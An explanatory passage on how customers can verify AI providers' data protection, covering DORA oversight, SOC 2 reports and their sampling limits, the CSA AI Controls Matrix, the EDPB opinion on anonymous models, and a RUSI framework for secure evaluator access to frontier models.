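DORA also lets regulators inspect critical providers directly, without being appointed by customers. The EU's financial authorities designate which providers are critical, and one of these authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each. It can examine records and data, take copies, question staff and inspect the provider's premises. If the provider does not cooperate, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion could be fined up to €1 million a day.

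The customers never see the records. The overseer sends its recommendations to the provider and to national regulators, who tell the affected financial firms about the risks it found. This is close to the ideal of reporting a result without disclosing the records behind it. The provider cannot choose the inspector or decline to take part.

However, the overseer's powers are weaker outside the EU. To inspect premises there, it needs the provider's consent, and the country's authorities must not object. These limits affect services that American companies run from the United States. The first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The overseer is also mainly concerned with whether financial firms can keep operating safely, so its inspectors may never examine what a model has memorized.

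### What a SOC 2 report tests

Most customers will never inspect a provider or have a regulator do it for them, but many can ask for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the standard for these reports. The provider describes its system and its controls, the rules and mechanisms it uses to manage risks. For example, a control might require a manager to approve any employee's access to customer files. An independent accounting firm then examines the controls against criteria for security and, if the provider chooses to include them, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Because confidentiality is optional, a customer worried about leaks should check that the report covers it.

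A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six to 12 months. For a control that operates many times, the accountants usually test a sample. Suppose they check 25 out of 2,000 approvals for access to customer files, and 2% of all the approvals are missing. The chance that the sample contains none of the missing ones is about

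0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60

A clean result shows that the control usually works, but rare failures could easily go unnoticed. These can still be serious, as with the misdirected responses in ChatGPT and Vertex AI.

The accountants can read tickets and logs that name many customers. Each customer receives a report that covers only what the accountants tested, what they found and where a control failed. This protects other customers well, but a reader cannot check the accountants' work.

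A SOC 2 examination does not measure what a model has memorized. The criteria set no limit on ε or on the success rate of a membership test, and the accountants would test whether two customers share a prompt cache only if the examination included a control for it. A model could therefore output one firm's contracts to another firm even if every listed control worked as described.

The report may also exclude companies that the provider relies on. The contract-review vendor could have a clean report that leaves out the model provider, so the law firm would need reports from both. Reports also usually list controls that customers must operate themselves. If a customer neglects one of these, the accountants' conclusion may not hold for that customer.

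Reports can also be out of date. A report covering 2025 might reach customers in February 2026 and remain the newest one until February 2027. If the provider replaced its model or caching software in March 2026, the report would not cover the new version. The provider also chooses and pays the accountants and decides which optional criteria to include. Professional rules require the accountants to be independent, but customers have less influence over the scope than they would in a pooled audit.

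### What the AI Controls Matrix asks

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security standards, has written a list of controls for AI called the AI Controls Matrix. It gives separate guidance to companies that build models, companies that build applications on them, and their customers. The matrix is voluntary unless a contract requires it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) calls for independent assessments at least once a year and asks auditors to confirm that the customer does not rely solely on the provider's audits. The customer's vendor contracts should include audit requirements, and vendors should show evidence that they have fixed the problems an audit finds. Auditors should also ask how the customer keeps its assurance up to date when a provider updates or retrains a model, since an annual report does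 not cover later changes.

Much of the yearly assessment concerns the customer's own use of AI, including its settings, internal controls and handling of suppliers. At the law firm, the auditor would check whether anyone had read the vendor's reports and followed up on their findings, which would not require access to the vendor's other customers.

The rule on yearly independent assessments also applies to model providers. A separate group of controls covers models, including the security of the training process, documentation and resistance to attacks. Under the customer guidelines, auditors should check that the customer requests and reviews evidence from model providers about how they develop their systems.

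The guidelines for customers are mostly instructions to verify that a policy or process exists. They do not specify a false positive rate for a membership test or the number of canaries an auditor should plant. Two providers could both satisfy a control on testing even if one had tested far more thoroughly, so the customer should ask for the test and its results.

### When a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous

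The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people and does not apply to anonymous information, so a provider has a reason to argue that its model is anonymous, even if the training data was not. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this argument in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator.

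The board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge each case separately. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person whose data was used in training:

1. Someone extracts that person's data directly from the model, including by statistical methods.
2. Someone obtains that person's data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

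The board requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" but gives no number. Regulators must consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Access also matters, because a model whose weights anyone can download faces more attacks than one that only a company's employees can use.

Evidence that a model is anonymous includes its resistance to membership inference, extraction, reproduction of training text and data reconstruction. Regulators should look at how many tests the provider ran, how often and how well. The board warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Regulators can also consider how the provider selected and cleaned its data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and whether internal or external auditors reviewed the work. If the provider's documents do not support its claim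 of anonymity, the regulator may find that the provider has failed in its duty to show compliance.

Because the standard applies to every person, a low average detection rate is not enough. Repeated documents are much easier to detect than those that appear once, so a provider that published only the average would hide the higher risk to people whose details were repeated most often.

Under the opinion, a company that deploys someone else's model should also make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer lawfully obtained any personal data the model still contains. Regulators would expect a closer look where the risks to people are greater.

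The protection is incomplete for the law firm because the GDPR covers people, not companies. A model could meet the board's definition of anonymous and still reveal the price of a merger or a fee formula, as long as no person could be identified from it. The opinion guides regulators and does not entitle a customer to see a provider's test results.

### Secure access for outside evaluators

An auditor who wants to find out what a model retains may need its weights and training data. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, examined how to grant such access safely. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and on consultations with a total of 39 experts. Google supported the project. They used three levels of access proposed by earlier researchers:

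| Level | What the evaluator can use |
|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and answers, with basic documentation |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Some internal values such as token probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, more documentation |
| AL3 (white-box) | Weights, architecture, training data and full development records |

An ordinary customer has roughly AL1 access. Many published membership tests need at least the token probabilities available at AL2, and searching the training data requires AL3.

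Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access contributes to different security risks. Every kind carried some risk. They rated changing a model's weights the most dangerous overall, and prompting the model and seeing evaluation results the least. Access to training data received the highest rating for accidental exposure, the risk that matters most to customers whose records are in that data. The ratings are expert judgments, which the researchers call indicative.

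In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. To reduce the risks of outside access, the framework recommends security checks on evaluators, logs of their sessions, credentials that expire automatically, a duty to destroy data afterward, and enclaves for access to weights. Evaluators must carry out some of these measures themselves, so customers have to trust the evaluators' security as well as their judgment.

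The framework mainly protects the developer's property and prevents misuse of the model. It does not treat other customers as a separate party, and it has no rule for what an evaluator should do after finding one customer's contract in the training data. It also does not cover inspections by regulators.

Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to advanced models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but the researchers note that people disagree about what is sufficient. In September 2025 the British government reported that evaluators struggled to get the information they needed, partly because of concerns about trade secrets and privacy.

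For now, developers largely decide which evaluators to admit and what to show them. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may hesitate to publish a finding the developer would dislike. Before relying on an evaluator's report, a customer should find out what level of access the evaluator had, who paid, and whether the developer could change or block the findings.
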